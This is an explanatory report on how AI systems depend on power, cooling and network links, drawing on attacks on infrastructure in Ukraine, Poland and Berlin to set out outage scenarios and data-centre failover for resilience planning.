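# AI systems when power and communications are attacked: dependence, fallback modes and hardening

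## What an AI system draws from the grid and the network

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers that need a steady supply of electricity, and most people reach them over a network. When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the answer usually comes from a data centre, a building full of computers that may be in another country. The answer arrives only if the data centre has power and working cooling, and the network can carry messages between it and the phone in both directions. Storms, faults and careless digging can interrupt these services in peacetime, but people who attack them in war or sabotage can choose a time when the disruption will do the most harm.

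*Contested conditions* are those in which an adversary is trying to cut or corrupt a system's power, links or sites. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both sides in Ukraine jamming communications (drowning radio signals in noise) and Russian forces jamming the satellite navigation that drones rely on. It also reports that in 2024 US officials revealed that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had long been inside American utilities, water systems and transport networks to prepare for sabotage. In such conditions, an AI system has to run on fewer outside resources, run without them, hand its work to people or stop. Which of these it can do depends on what it normally draws from outside.

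### Training, inference and the places a model can run

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. *Training* is the computation that sets these numbers from data, usually on many processors working in step. *Inference* is running the finished model to get an answer. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of inference in the large language models behind chatbots. The model first processes the whole prompt, then produces the reply one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It caches intermediate results for every token so far, because recomputing them at each step would be very slow. The cache is normally in the memory of the processors handling the conversation, so if they lose power, another machine has to process the conversation again from the beginning.

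Interruptions affect training and inference differently. If a training run stops for an hour, it loses little more than that hour, provided its operators saved a recent copy of its state (a *checkpoint*), but an inference service fails everyone who needed an answer during the outage. Losing a network link is also much worse for inference, because the service can no longer reach users outside the building. A training run with all its processors and data on one site can continue for a long time without an outside connection.

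A finished model can run in a distant cloud data centre, on a server near its users (in an office basement, at a mobile-phone mast, in a military vehicle) or on the device itself. Engineers call the last two places the *edge*, and a computer there an *edge device*. Where a model can run depends largely on memory. A model with N weights of b bits each occupies N × b / 8 bytes, so one with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes 140 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues point out that this is more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100, a widely used data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI computing).

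Newer hardware has enough memory for that example. The Rubin GPU from NVIDIA, which also makes the H100, is now in full production and has 288 gigabytes. But models have grown too. NVIDIA's performance comparisons use Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights and at 16 bits would fill the memory of seven Rubins. Google's Gemini Nano, a much smaller model made for phones, has 1.8 or 3.25 billion weights, depending on the version. Storing each weight in fewer bits (*quantisation*) reduces the memory any of these models needs, usually with some loss of quality.

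Small models typically perform worse than the best cloud models, and Chen and colleagues see the nearby server as a compromise, with more memory than a phone and a shorter network path than the cloud. They also describe splitting one model between the device, a nearby server and the cloud. In normal conditions, this lets a phone use a model too large for it to hold. Under attack, splitting the model looks like a poor choice because a single broken link can stop it from working.

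### From the grid to the chip

An ordinary data centre of a few megawatts (MW) can connect to the local distribution network. One that needs more than 100 MW should connect to the high-voltage transmission grid, according to Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*. Transformers lower the voltage, typically to 480 volts in the United States and 400 in Europe and Asia. The current then passes through an *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS), which converts it to direct current, keeps a battery charged and converts it back to alternating current. When the grid fails, the battery carries the load for the short time the backup generators, usually diesel, take to start. Distribution units carry the power to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Further converters lower the voltage to the 0.8 to 1.2 volts that the processor uses, according to Jensen,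 Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*.

The way data centers supply power to their racks is changing because newer racks need too much current at the usual 48 volts, as *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026) explains. Current is power divided by voltage, so a rack of 100 kilowatts (kW) at 48 volts takes over 2,000 amperes, and a rack of 1 megawatt (MW), which the industry is now preparing for, would take about 20,000. Conductors for that much current hardly fit in a cabinet, so the large operators are moving to direct current at around 800 volts, which cuts the current for a 1 MW rack to about 1,250 amperes.

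The change to direct current has both benefits and drawbacks for resilience to attack. On-site batteries and generators can connect directly to the direct-current supply, with fewer conversion stages between them and the chips. But direct current is harder to interrupt during a fault, so it needs more rigorous protection, as *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) notes. Compact electronic transformers may one day replace the bulky ones at the substation, but according to Lee and colleagues they are not yet reliable enough to do so completely.

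*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GPUs in five buildings of about 30 MW each. Every building has four halls, and every hall has three main switchboards. Each switchboard can carry around 3 MW, of which the planners allotted 2.7 MW to computing and 0.3 MW to cooling and other mechanical equipment. Below the switchboards, panels rated at up to 197.5 kW feed the racks. Meta treats each hall as a separate failure domain, meaning that a fault in one should leave the others running. The harm from a failure depends heavily on where it happens, since losing a panel would cut power to a few racks, losing a switchboard would remove about 3 MW, and losing a substation shared by all the buildings would shut down the whole site.

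Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat, so cooling is a second load that must not stop. Song and colleagues put cooling at 10 to 20 percent of consumption. According to ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, air-cooled servers have a time constant (roughly, the time they take to warm up) of 5 to 10 minutes. In tests, liquid-cooled servers at full load slowed down to avoid overheating about 30 seconds after the liquid stopped flowing. Those servers were rated at no more than 160 watts. Today's run far hotter, so they may well have less than 30 seconds.

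Dense AI racks can hardly fall back on air cooling. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 35 kW per rack, and *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists liquid cooling as mandatory for NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell racks, which draw 120 to 140 kW. The pumps need backup power as much as the processors do. Meta's site, which has no central liquid cooling, partly works around this by placing two cooling racks beside each computing rack to transfer heat from a local liquid loop into the air of the hall. This takes up floor space but avoids the need for a shared chilled-water system that could fail.

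The largest AI campuses now use as much power as cities. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle had about 1,037 MW of computing capacity in November 2026, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Cooling adds to the campus's demand. With Epoch AI's default multiplier of 1.2 for the large cloud companies, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 MW at its peak. These are outsiders' estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its computing-power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Inference can run on much smaller sites, typically of 10 to 30 MW, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026).

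Individual processors also draw more power than they used to. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tracks the energy use of AI services, lists manufacturers' ratings of 300 watts for Amazon's Trainium2, 700 for NVIDIA's H100 and 1,000 for its later B200. The GPUs at Meta's site can draw up to 1,200 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports 2,300 watts for Rubin, based on an unofficial source.

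| Level | Electrical power | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Largest campus | about 1,000 MW for computing alone | Epoch AI |
| Typical inference site | 10–30 MW | Bashir and colleagues |
| One main switchboard | about 3 MW | Ardestani and colleagues |
| One rack of 72 GPUs | 120–140 kW | *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* |
| One data-centre processor | 300–1,200 W, the newest reportedly 2,300 W | *Token Arena*, Ardestani and colleagues, Tom's Hardware |
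| One edge board | 5–25 W | round figure for small boards such as NVIDIA's lesser Jetsons |

### From the device to the data centre and back

A request leaves the device by cable, or by radio to a mast or wireless router. The local carrier takes it to an internet exchange point, a building where networks exchange traffic. From there it travels along a long-distance cable, on land or on the seabed, to the data centre. Where no cable reaches, a satellite carries it for part of the route. Inside the data centre, a general-purpose network brings the request to a server. At Meta's site, this network provides 200 gigabits per second per GPU, and a separate network for exchanging data between GPUs provides four times as much. The reply returns to the device, sometimes by a different route.

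The device usually has to look up the service's address first, and the service has to check who the user is. Both steps depend on other servers, sometimes in other locations, so a model can be unreachable even when every cable to it is intact.

Distance adds some delay. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a data centre 6,000 km away adds 60 milliseconds to each exchange. A geostationary satellite, some 36,000 km up, adds nearly half a second, because the request and the reply must each travel up to the satellite and back down. A chatbot's user will hardly mind this delay, but it is too long for a vehicle that has to detect whether the shape ahead is a person.

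Bandwidth varies far more than delay does. The rates below, apart from Meta's, are round figures for links that are working well. Users often share a link's bandwidth, and jamming or bad weather can greatly reduce it. The last two columns give the time to send a 5-megabyte photograph and the 140-gigabyte model described above.

| Link | Typical rate | Photograph | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between GPUs at Meta's site, per GPU | 800 gigabits/s | 0.05 milliseconds | 1.4 seconds |
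| Business fibre line | 10 gigabits/s | 4 milliseconds | 2 minutes |
| 5G phone or low-orbit satellite terminal, receiving | 100 megabits/s | 0.4 seconds | 3 hours |
| Broadband tactical radio | 5 megabits/s | 8 seconds | 2.6 days |
| Narrowband tactical radio | 16 kilobits/s | 42 minutes | over 2 years |

A typed question of 2,000 characters takes only about a second to send on the slowest of these links. A soldier with a narrowband radio can therefore still consult a remote language model by text, but cannot send it drone video. The soldier also cannot download a replacement model once trouble has started, so anything that will run locally has to be on the device beforehand.

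Armed forces call these conditions *DDIL*, for communications that are denied, disrupted, intermittent or limited (CSIS uses "disconnected" for the first word). The term covers very different situations. A unit with no link needs a machine that can work alone, while a unit with a low-bandwidth but steady link mostly needs one that sends less data. Units may also stop transmitting by choice, to stay hidden. CSIS describes how antennas, generators and radio emissions revealed command posts in Ukraine, which the other side then destroyed. A unit that stops transmitting loses its cloud services as completely as if it had been jammed.

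### What sets AI apart from other computing

Much of what engineers know about backing up power and communications for hospitals, banks and ordinary data centres also applies to AI systems. The first difference is how AI loads the grid. Electricity companies have always relied on what Bashir and colleagues call load diversity: millions of customers switch things on and off at different moments, so total demand stays smooth. Training lacks this diversity because tens of thousands of GPUs compute and pause together. Jensen and colleagues describe a job on 50,000 GPUs that may draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while the processors exchange results. AI racks also draw more power, at over 100 kW each compared with about 30 kW for an older rack of ordinary servers, so a backup system built for older racks will not support them.

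Power equipment takes longer to replace than the computers it supplies. Operators of large data centres expect servers to fail all the time and use software to route around the dead ones. Bashir and colleagues argue that this approach does not transfer to the high-voltage grid, where no part is cheap enough to treat as disposable and replacements take years to arrive. Song and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's finding that average lead times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

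Moving to a new site is also slow. Song and colleagues list seven years from planning to grid connection for new data centres in Virginia and ten in Amsterdam and Tokyo. Ardestani and colleagues, who work at a company that buys tens of thousands of GPUs, say that electricity has overtaken chips as the main constraint. A powered, cooled and connected hall is therefore harder to replace than the machines in it.

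Most ordinary software, such as a map or a spreadsheet, works nearly as well on a laptop when the cloud is unavailable. The best AI models are too large to run on a laptop, so users have to fall back on a weaker model, and someone has to find out in advance what it gets wrong.

### Four kinds of loss

A *degraded mode* is a way of running with less power, less bandwidth or fewer functions than normal. It differs from a malfunction because it is planned. For example, a service might be designed to answer only in text when its satellite link has little bandwidth. If it kept trying to send video and timed out, it would be malfunctioning.

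Cutting a processor's power by a fifth can reduce its performance by less than a fifth. Ardestani and colleagues model a GPU's performance as f(p) and the total power the site uses for it as g(p), where p is the GPU's own power limit. They find that f(p)/g(p) is highest when p is 80 percent of the maximum, so lowering the limit from 100 to 80 percent reduces performance proportionally less than it reduces the site's power use. Below that, performance suffers more. Memory bandwidth holds steady between 1,200 and 1,000 watts but drops by 15 percent at 800. Meta did this work to fit more GPUs into a fixed power supply, but an operator facing a power shortage could use the same curve.

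What kind of degraded mode helps depends on what the attack has taken away.

In a power failure, the machines and the network still work but the site lacks electricity. Stored fuel and batteries help, and so does sending users to another site, which they can reach because the network still works. Data centres can lose grid power even without a blackout. In July 2024, a single transmission fault in Northern Virginia disturbed the voltage, and about 1,500 MW of data centre load disconnected from the grid within seconds.

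When the network link fails, a data centre can keep running, but its users cannot reach it. More diesel for the generators does not restore access. Users need another route to the data centre or a model they can run locally, and an autonomous machine needs rules for what it may do without its operator. A training run on a single site may need no outside connection for some time.

A long regional blackout is likely to cut off both power and communications, even if the attacker only aimed at the power, because phone masts and routers also run on electricity and their batteries run out. The only AI left is what people have with them, and stored energy limits how long it can run. A one-kilowatt-hour battery runs a 25-watt edge board for 40 hours, a single H100 for less than an hour and a half, and a 120 kW rack for 30 seconds.

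If fire, missiles or flooding destroy the machines in a data center, restoring power won't bring them back. The operator is left with whatever it had already copied elsewhere, most importantly weights and data, and any spare processors at other sites. Losing a substation is technically a loss of power, since the data halls it supplies may be undamaged. But if a large transformer takes years to replace, the operator has to plan as though the site were gone.

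## Deciding which outages to plan for

A planning scenario for an AI system needs a cause, a duration and a list of what fails together. The duration determines how much battery, fuel or local computing the operator has to buy. The list is easier to forget, and a mistake in it can make the purchase useless. For example, a spare satellite terminal won't work if it is plugged into the same dead socket as the router it was meant to replace. Manufacturers' failure rates are of limited help because they cover wear, not deliberate damage. The record of attacks is a better guide, though most of it comes from Ukraine.

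### Attacks on the grid

The first cyberattack known to have caused a blackout came on 23 December 2015. Intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, which left about 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours. They also set backup power supplies in the companies' buildings to switch off, and flooded a call centre with bogus calls so customers could not report faults. A year later, malware cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. Both blackouts were short because crews could go to the substations and close the breakers by hand.

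Missiles and drones have since done far more damage than malware. DiXi Group, a Kyiv energy think tank, estimates that Russia used about 2,800 of them against the energy system in 2022–2024 and 12,800 in 2025 and early 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine. *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* (Carr, Kalynych et al., 2026) reports that Russia concentrated on high-voltage substations in the first winter and on thermal and hydroelectric power stations, which take longer to restore, in the next two. In 2025/26 it turned to gas production, combined heat and power plants, and the smaller substations of local distributors.

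That last winter was the worst. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, estimates that Ukraine lost the use of about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity to damage or destruction, more than half of what it had beforehand. The Kyiv Independent's *Situation remains difficult* (2026) reports that nuclear plants were still partly disconnected from the grid a day after a mass attack on 7 February. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Needs $91B to Fix Energy System Over Next 10 Years* (2026) mentions blackouts of more than 48 hours.

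The attacks intensified again in autumn 2026. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) cites the energy ministry's count of more than 1,000 strikes since September, aimed at substations that route power across several regions. *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, also says the attacks aim to break the links between regions. Outages are generally longer further east, but the region at greatest risk is Ternopil, in the west, because it has no power stations of its own. Distance from the front is therefore a poor measure of how secure a site's electricity supply is.

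Outage figures from Ukraine measure two different things. When power is short, the grid operator, Ukrenergo, cuts off groups of customers in rotation. DiXi Group's *Electricity outages lasted 2 thousand hours for Ukrainian households in 2024* counts the hours when these rotating cuts were in force, which is more than any one home spent without power. Other sources give the hours without power for a customer in a particular place. The table lists the two measures separately.

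| When | Where | Rota in force | Customer without power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All or most regions | 1,951 hours (22% of the year) | | DiXi Group |
| 13 January 2026 | Whole country | | About 10 hours (planned) | Carr and colleagues |
| Early February 2026 | Kyiv | | 22 hours or more a day, for several days | The Kyiv Independent |
| March 2026 | At least some regions | 284 hours (38% of the month) | | DiXi Group |
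| April 2026 | All regions | 50 hours (7% of the month) | | DiXi Group |
| Late November 2026 | Worst-hit places | | Up to 16 hours a day | LB.ua |

By 4 December, Ukrenergo had extended round-the-clock outages to most regions, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Fix it, get hit again*.

Most of these figures describe households, but a data centre is a business, and Ukrenergo limits supply to industry and business under a separate schedule. DiXi Group lists four days in April when it did so even though households had no planned outages. The time of day also matters. In March the cuts fell mostly between 8 a.m. and midnight (DiXi Group, *10 days in March passed for Ukrainians without planned electricity outages*, 2026), so an operator could have recharged batteries at night and postponed non-urgent work until then. That would have been much harder in February, when rotating outages ran around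 the clock.

Repair times are too optimistic as estimates of how long an outage will last. OSW says crews can usually repair drone damage within several to a dozen hours, but Ukraine's energy minister says Russia also attacks the repair crews, and ABC News describes some areas as repeated targets. A plan should allow for a second strike before the first repair is finished. It should also allow for failures that start elsewhere on the grid. On 31 January, cascading failures spread across seven Ukrainian regions and Moldova, on a grid that the attacks and a harsh winter had weakened.

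Other European countries have had much less damage, but two cases are useful to planners because they happened in peacetime. On 29 December 2025, attackers broke into the computers of more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant serving nearly half a million people. The main account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) notes that electricity and heat kept flowing. But the attackers destroyed data and damaged control equipment, and *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* describes a loss of "view and control", meaning that grid operators could no longer monitor or command the sites.

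In August, a follow-up from CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that attackers had hit a second heat and power plant in the same month as the first. They used a route investigators had not seen before, through a private APN, which is a closed gateway in a mobile operator's network that companies use to reach remote equipment without exposing it to the internet. An operator who counts such a link as the safe backup should probably check it again. The Hacker News (2026) reports that investigators disagree about which group was responsible, but that makes little difference to a backup plan.

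The Berlin attack was much simpler and did more harm. On 3 January 2026, arsonists set fire to a cable bridge in the south-west of the city. About 100,000 people, more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes lost power, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026). The grid company needed around 100 hours to reconnect everyone. Stromnetz Berlin's *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026) calls the outage the longest in the city's post-war history.

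Some customers got power back sooner. Five hospitals had it by noon on the second day, according to the Wikipedia article *2026 arson attack on the Berlin power grid*, while about 24,700 households were still waiting on the fourth. Data centre operators should find out in advance where their site comes in the order of reconnection. Even after power returned, the grid was less able to withstand a second fire, because Stromnetz Berlin had connected the district through temporary lines and expected to restore the original network only by the end of the year (*Steglitz-Zehlendorf*, 2026).

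### Attacks on cables, satellites and navigation signals

In *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, Chan, Santry and Hawkins distinguish reversible losses of a link, such as temporary jamming, from irreversible ones, such as destroyed equipment. If a loss is reversible and short, it may be best to carry on without the link until it returns. They add that soldiers often do not notice that their radios are affected, so the real duration of an outage includes the time it takes someone to realise that messages have stopped arriving.

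Seabed cables are slow to repair because a specialist ship has to reach the break and lift the cable. In February 2024, three cables failed in the Red Sea, probably because a cargo ship crippled by Houthi forces dragged its anchor across them. Repairs took months, partly because crews needed permission to work in Yemeni waters. More cables failed near Jeddah in September 2025, and Microsoft warned its cloud customers of longer delays while it sent traffic by other routes. Cable failures usually slow service in a well-connected country without stopping it, but a country with only one or two cables can lose most of its capacity.

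Several undersea cables in the Baltic have broken, and prosecutors have struggled to prove which breaks were sabotage. Two data cables broke within two days in November 2024, and crews repaired both in under two weeks. On 25 December, a power cable between Finland and Estonia failed along with four data cables. Finnish police suspected that a single tanker's anchor had caused the damage. The power cable did not return to service until the following June. For planners, the motive matters less than whether one anchor could damage both power and communications.

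The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Iran's security chief publicly warned in October 2026 that data centres and the subsea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. An operator in the Gulf that relies on those cables to reach a distant cloud region cannot treat that region as a backup that is safe from the same war.

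Satellite links don't rely on seabed cables, but they have shared weak points too. As Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers wiped tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network. The satellite was unharmed, but many customers needed new modems, and thousands of wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring. On 24 July 2025, SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service failed around the world for about two and a half hours. The company blamed the software that runs its core network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front and that units had flown missions without their usual video feed.

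As far as is known, no one attacked Starlink that night, but the failure is a good test of a backup plan. Starlink has thousands of satellites and a user can buy any number of terminals, yet all of them stopped together because they depended on the same software. A second Starlink terminal is therefore a backup if the first one breaks, but not for any larger failure.

Jamming is more local. In Ukraine, it often cuts frontline troops off from their headquarters, according to CSIS. It can last as long as the jammer has power and stays within range, so planners for a fixed site near a front should not assume it will end by itself. Jamming can also affect places well beyond the battlefield. In spring 2024, interference with satellite navigation led Finnair to suspend flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month.

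Satellite navigation signals also provide exact time, so jamming is a problem even for users who do not need them for location. Many 5G networks need their masts to keep within about 1.5 microseconds of a common clock, and the masts often take the time from satellites. A mast that loses the signal can rely on its own clock for hours to a day or more, depending on the clock's quality. *Spoofing*, or sending a false signal that the receiver treats as real, is harder to deal with because the mast may accept the wrong time and not switch to its own clock.

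Governments also cut links on purpose. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. The Taliban disconnected nearly all of Afghanistan for about 48 hours in September 2025, and Iran's shutdown of January 2026 lasted for weeks. Russian authorities have repeatedly switched off mobile internet in whole regions, saying this stops Ukrainian drones from using the network. In these cases the power stays on and the equipment works, but a second internet provider does not help because the order applies to it too.

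### Why links fail soon after the power

Backup batteries in mobile masts typically last a few hours. Telephone exchanges also have batteries, and larger ones often have generators. The street cabinets that connect homes to the fixed network may have very little backup, and a home router usually has none.

The accidental blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 showed how quickly a power failure can cut internet access. The two countries' grids collapsed shortly after noon. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, measured the combined traffic from fixed and mobile connections. Portugal's traffic fell by about half at once and was about 90 percent below the previous week's level within five hours. Spain's was down about 60 percent at once and later about 80 percent. The sudden drop came largely from homes and offices whose routers had lost power. The slower decline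 is consistent with masts and phones running out of battery, though some people may have stopped browsing to save charge. Most customers had power again by the next morning.

A smaller blackout does less damage to the mobile network, since masts outside the area still work and can cover some of it. The Wikipedia article on the Berlin blackout lists 18 O2 transmitters and 38 Vodafone sites as affected. It attributes most fixed-network problems to failed street cabinets and to customers' own equipment having no power. A router battery would have helped only customers whose cabinet was still running.

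Repeated outages are worse for masts than the length of each outage suggests, because batteries need time to recharge. In Kyiv in early February, when there were at most two hours of power a day, a mast with a four-hour battery could have worked for at most six hours a day, and probably fewer, since two hours is unlikely to refill the battery. OSW adds that constant switching on and off wears out grid equipment.

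Power grids also depend on communications. Grid operators use communications links to monitor and switch remote equipment, which is why the attack in Poland could do harm without stopping any generators. If those links fail during a blackout, crews have to drive to the substations, as they did in 2015, and the blackout is likely to last longer.

### Why multiplying failure rates understates the risk

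Engineers often estimate the chance of losing two things at once by multiplying their separate failure rates. If a site has two power feeds and each is down 1 percent of the time, multiplication gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or about 53 minutes a year with both down. This is correct only if the failures are independent. The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the chance that feed B is down when feed A is down. Now suppose that both feeds cross the same bridge, and that half of A's outages therefore take out B as well. P(B | A) is then 0.5, and the site is without both feeds for about 44 hours a year, 50 times the first estimate.

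Ukraine's outage data allow a rough test on a real grid. In March 2026, the rota was in force somewhere in the country for 284 of the month's 744 hours, so no single region can have had it for more than 38.2 percent of the time. Suppose an operator kept copies of a service in five regions and assumed that they failed independently. The rota should then have been in force in all five at once for at most 0.382⁵ = 0.8 percent of the month, or six hours. DiXi Group's figures show that it was in force in every region at once for 74 hours. (The rota did not cut off every customer at the same moment, so some of the five sites might still have had power.)

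Engineers who know that two systems share a bridge or a grid can correct their estimates for it. An attacker makes this harder, because P(B | A), the probability that B fails if A does, then depends partly on someone's decision. If the feeds' failure probabilities are simply multiplied together, adding a third feed across the same bridge divides the estimated risk by another 100, but an arsonist could still disable all three with one fire. A more useful measure is the smallest number of places someone would have to hit to stop the service, together with how hard each is to reach. In Berlin, an attack on one cable bridge blacked out 45,000 households.

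Attackers also choose when to strike. The Polish attack came during severe winter weather, and the Berlin fire was in early January. *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026) reports a UN commission of inquiry's conclusion that Russia intentionally directed attacks at civilian objects in its campaign against Ukraine's energy system. Those attacks have come mainly in autumn and winter, when demand peaks. Averaging outages over the whole year hides their concentration in the months when the grid has the least spare capacity.

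Backups can also be attacked, or run short because of the same outage that makes people need them. Most backup generators burn diesel. OSW reports that Russia has destroyed fuel depots across Ukraine since the start of the war, which prevents the country from building up large reserves. Power cuts also made people run generators more, and fuel imports in February 2026 were almost 50 percent higher than a year earlier. War in Iran then raised the price of diesel at Ukrainian filling stations by 35 percent in under a month. Importers kept supplying fuel, so the generators could keep running, but a plan that treated power and fuel supply as separate risks would have missed these connections.

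Past rates also go out of date quickly when the other side adapts. Carr and colleagues modelled Ukraine's coming winter in October 2025 and again in November, after further attacks. The second forecast had six times as much unmet demand as the first, with shortages in 35 percent of the hours from December to March. It assumed there would be no more strikes, but there were many.

Failure rates are still the right tool for planning for worn-out pumps and careless digging, which cause most outages in a country at peace. But it is a mistake to apply them to an attack.

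### Scenarios from a moment to months

A scenario can be as short as a sentence. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine could face 5 hours of daily power outages* (2026) quotes the head of Ukrenergo as saying that Ukraine could have outages of up to five hours a day in July and August if at least a week of high temperatures coincided with renewed mass strikes. This gives planners a duration and a cause, and it combines two events they might otherwise treat separately. They would only need to add a list of what else would fail.

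The scenarios below provide that list. Their durations are planning values, rounded up from the cases above where a relevant case exists. The first row is based on the 2024 transmission fault in Northern Virginia, and the last on Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. Six months after the strikes, Amazon concluded that it could not restore the data and resources that customers had kept only at two of the sites.

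| Scenario and cause | Plan for | What fails together | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage dip, from a fault or strike on a distant line | Under a second | Grid supply to many data centres, which switch to backup at once | Links and machines |
| Failure of a satellite network, from bad software or a cyberattack | 3 hours; weeks if modems need replacing | Every terminal on that network | Power, cables, other satellite networks |
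| National blackout, from an accident or mass strikes | 24 hours | Grid power; most home and mobile internet within about 5 hours | Sites with their own power and a powered route out |
| Rolling outages, from damage to power stations and substations | 16 hours a day for a winter | Grid power, masts with flat batteries; fuel may run short | Some hours of grid power, often at night |
| Near-total outage in one city, from repeated strikes | 22 hours a day for a week | Grid power, heating, masts that cannot recharge | Two hours a day for charging |
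| Arson on a shared cable route | 5 days, then months on temporary lines | Every feed on that route, street cabinets, some masts | Everything outside the district |
| Jamming or spoofing | As long as the jammer is in range | Radio links, satellite positions, possibly mobile network timing | Power, cables, local computing |
| Internet shutdown by government order | 2 days to several weeks | All public internet providers in the area | Power, local networks and computing |
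| Seabed cable cuts, from anchors or sabotage | 2 weeks; months in a war zone | Cables on the same route, sometimes including power cables | Domestic links, slower routes abroad |
| Destruction of a site | 6 months or more | Machines, data stored only there, possibly neighbouring sites | Copies outside the range of the same attack |

Few operators need to prepare for every outage in the table. Berlin's is the only one of its kind there since 1945, so an ordinary office could reasonably decide not to buy five days of fuel in case of another. A hospital or an ambulance service has more to lose and should probably buy the fuel.

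Suppose an ambulance service uses a cloud model to transcribe emergency calls and sort them by urgency. It has a fibre line, a backup 5G router and eight hours of battery power. The service would get through a voltage dip, and a satellite failure would not affect it. In a national blackout, however, the street cabinet serving the fibre line and the 5G mast could both fail before the battery was half empty. A larger battery would not restore the connection, nor would it help during a government internet shutdown. A model small enough to run in the control room would keep working in both cases for as long as the room had power, and a generator with five days of fuel would also cover the Berlin scenario.

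## Keeping a data centre running when the grid fails

An ambulance control room can store five days of diesel in a tank on site, but a 100 MW data centre would burn about three million litres in that time. To switch to generator power, the data centre also needs its batteries, switches, engines and pumps to work in the right order within about a minute. Several large sites that lost power in recent years had plenty of fuel, but a step in this sequence had failed.

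### From the voltage dip to the generators

The table follows one grid failure at a typical large site. Exact times depend on the design.

| Time after the fault | What should happen | What can fail | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 milliseconds | Capacitors in the power supplies carry the servers | Switches for pump and chiller motors drop out | Temperatures rise while the servers run normally |
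| Milliseconds to a minute | UPS batteries carry the load | Aged battery cells, or a UPS that switches too slowly | Racks go dark at once |
| 10–60 seconds | Generators start, synchronise and take the load | Flat starter batteries, faulty breakers | Battery charge keeps falling after the first minute |
| 1–10 minutes | Chillers restart | Controls that need a manual reset | Cooling water warms up and processors slow down |
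| Hours to days | Generators run on stored fuel, then on deliveries | Clogged filters, worn engines, late tankers | Engines drop out one by one |
| After the grid returns | The site moves back in stages and recharges | Another dip before the batteries are full | The next outage leaves far less battery time |

A short circuit on a transmission line pulls down the voltage over a wide area until circuit breakers disconnect the line, normally within a tenth of a second. Servers can cope with most such dips. Under the ITIC curve, the computer industry's voltage guideline, equipment should tolerate a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds, a fall to 70 percent of normal for half a second and a fall to 80 percent for ten seconds.

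The cooling equipment may be more fragile. In August 2023, a voltage dip in Sydney tripped the chillers at a Microsoft data centre while the servers stayed on. Several chillers did not restart by themselves, and the night team of three could not reach them all before the water became too warm for some to start. Microsoft had to shut down two halls of working servers.

In the most common type of UPS at large sites, current always passes through the converters, so the batteries take over without a gap. Some operators save energy with an "eco mode", in which grid power bypasses the converters and the UPS has to switch to batteries within milliseconds when the grid fails. Either way, all power reaches the servers through the UPS, including power from the generators. When the grid supply to a Google data centre in Ohio failed in March 2025, the UPS batteries failed too. Part of Google's cloud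 region was down for about six hours, and engineers had to bypass the UPS to get generator power to the machines.

A 100 MW site needs 34 generators of 3 MW each and might install 40. If each one fails to start once in a hundred attempts, at least one will fail in about a third of outages (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33). The six spares are easily enough for these isolated failures, but not for failures with a shared cause, such as a bad fuel delivery or a fault in the generators' common controls.

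Cloudflare reported that in November 2023 an electrical fault shut down both the grid supply and the generators at a data centre near Portland, Oregon, where it rented space. The batteries should have lasted ten minutes but began to fail after four. The generators had to be restarted by hand, but the electronic door locks had no backup power, and the night shift consisted of security guards and one technician who had been in the job for a week. An attacker would probably choose a time when there were similarly few experienced staff on site.

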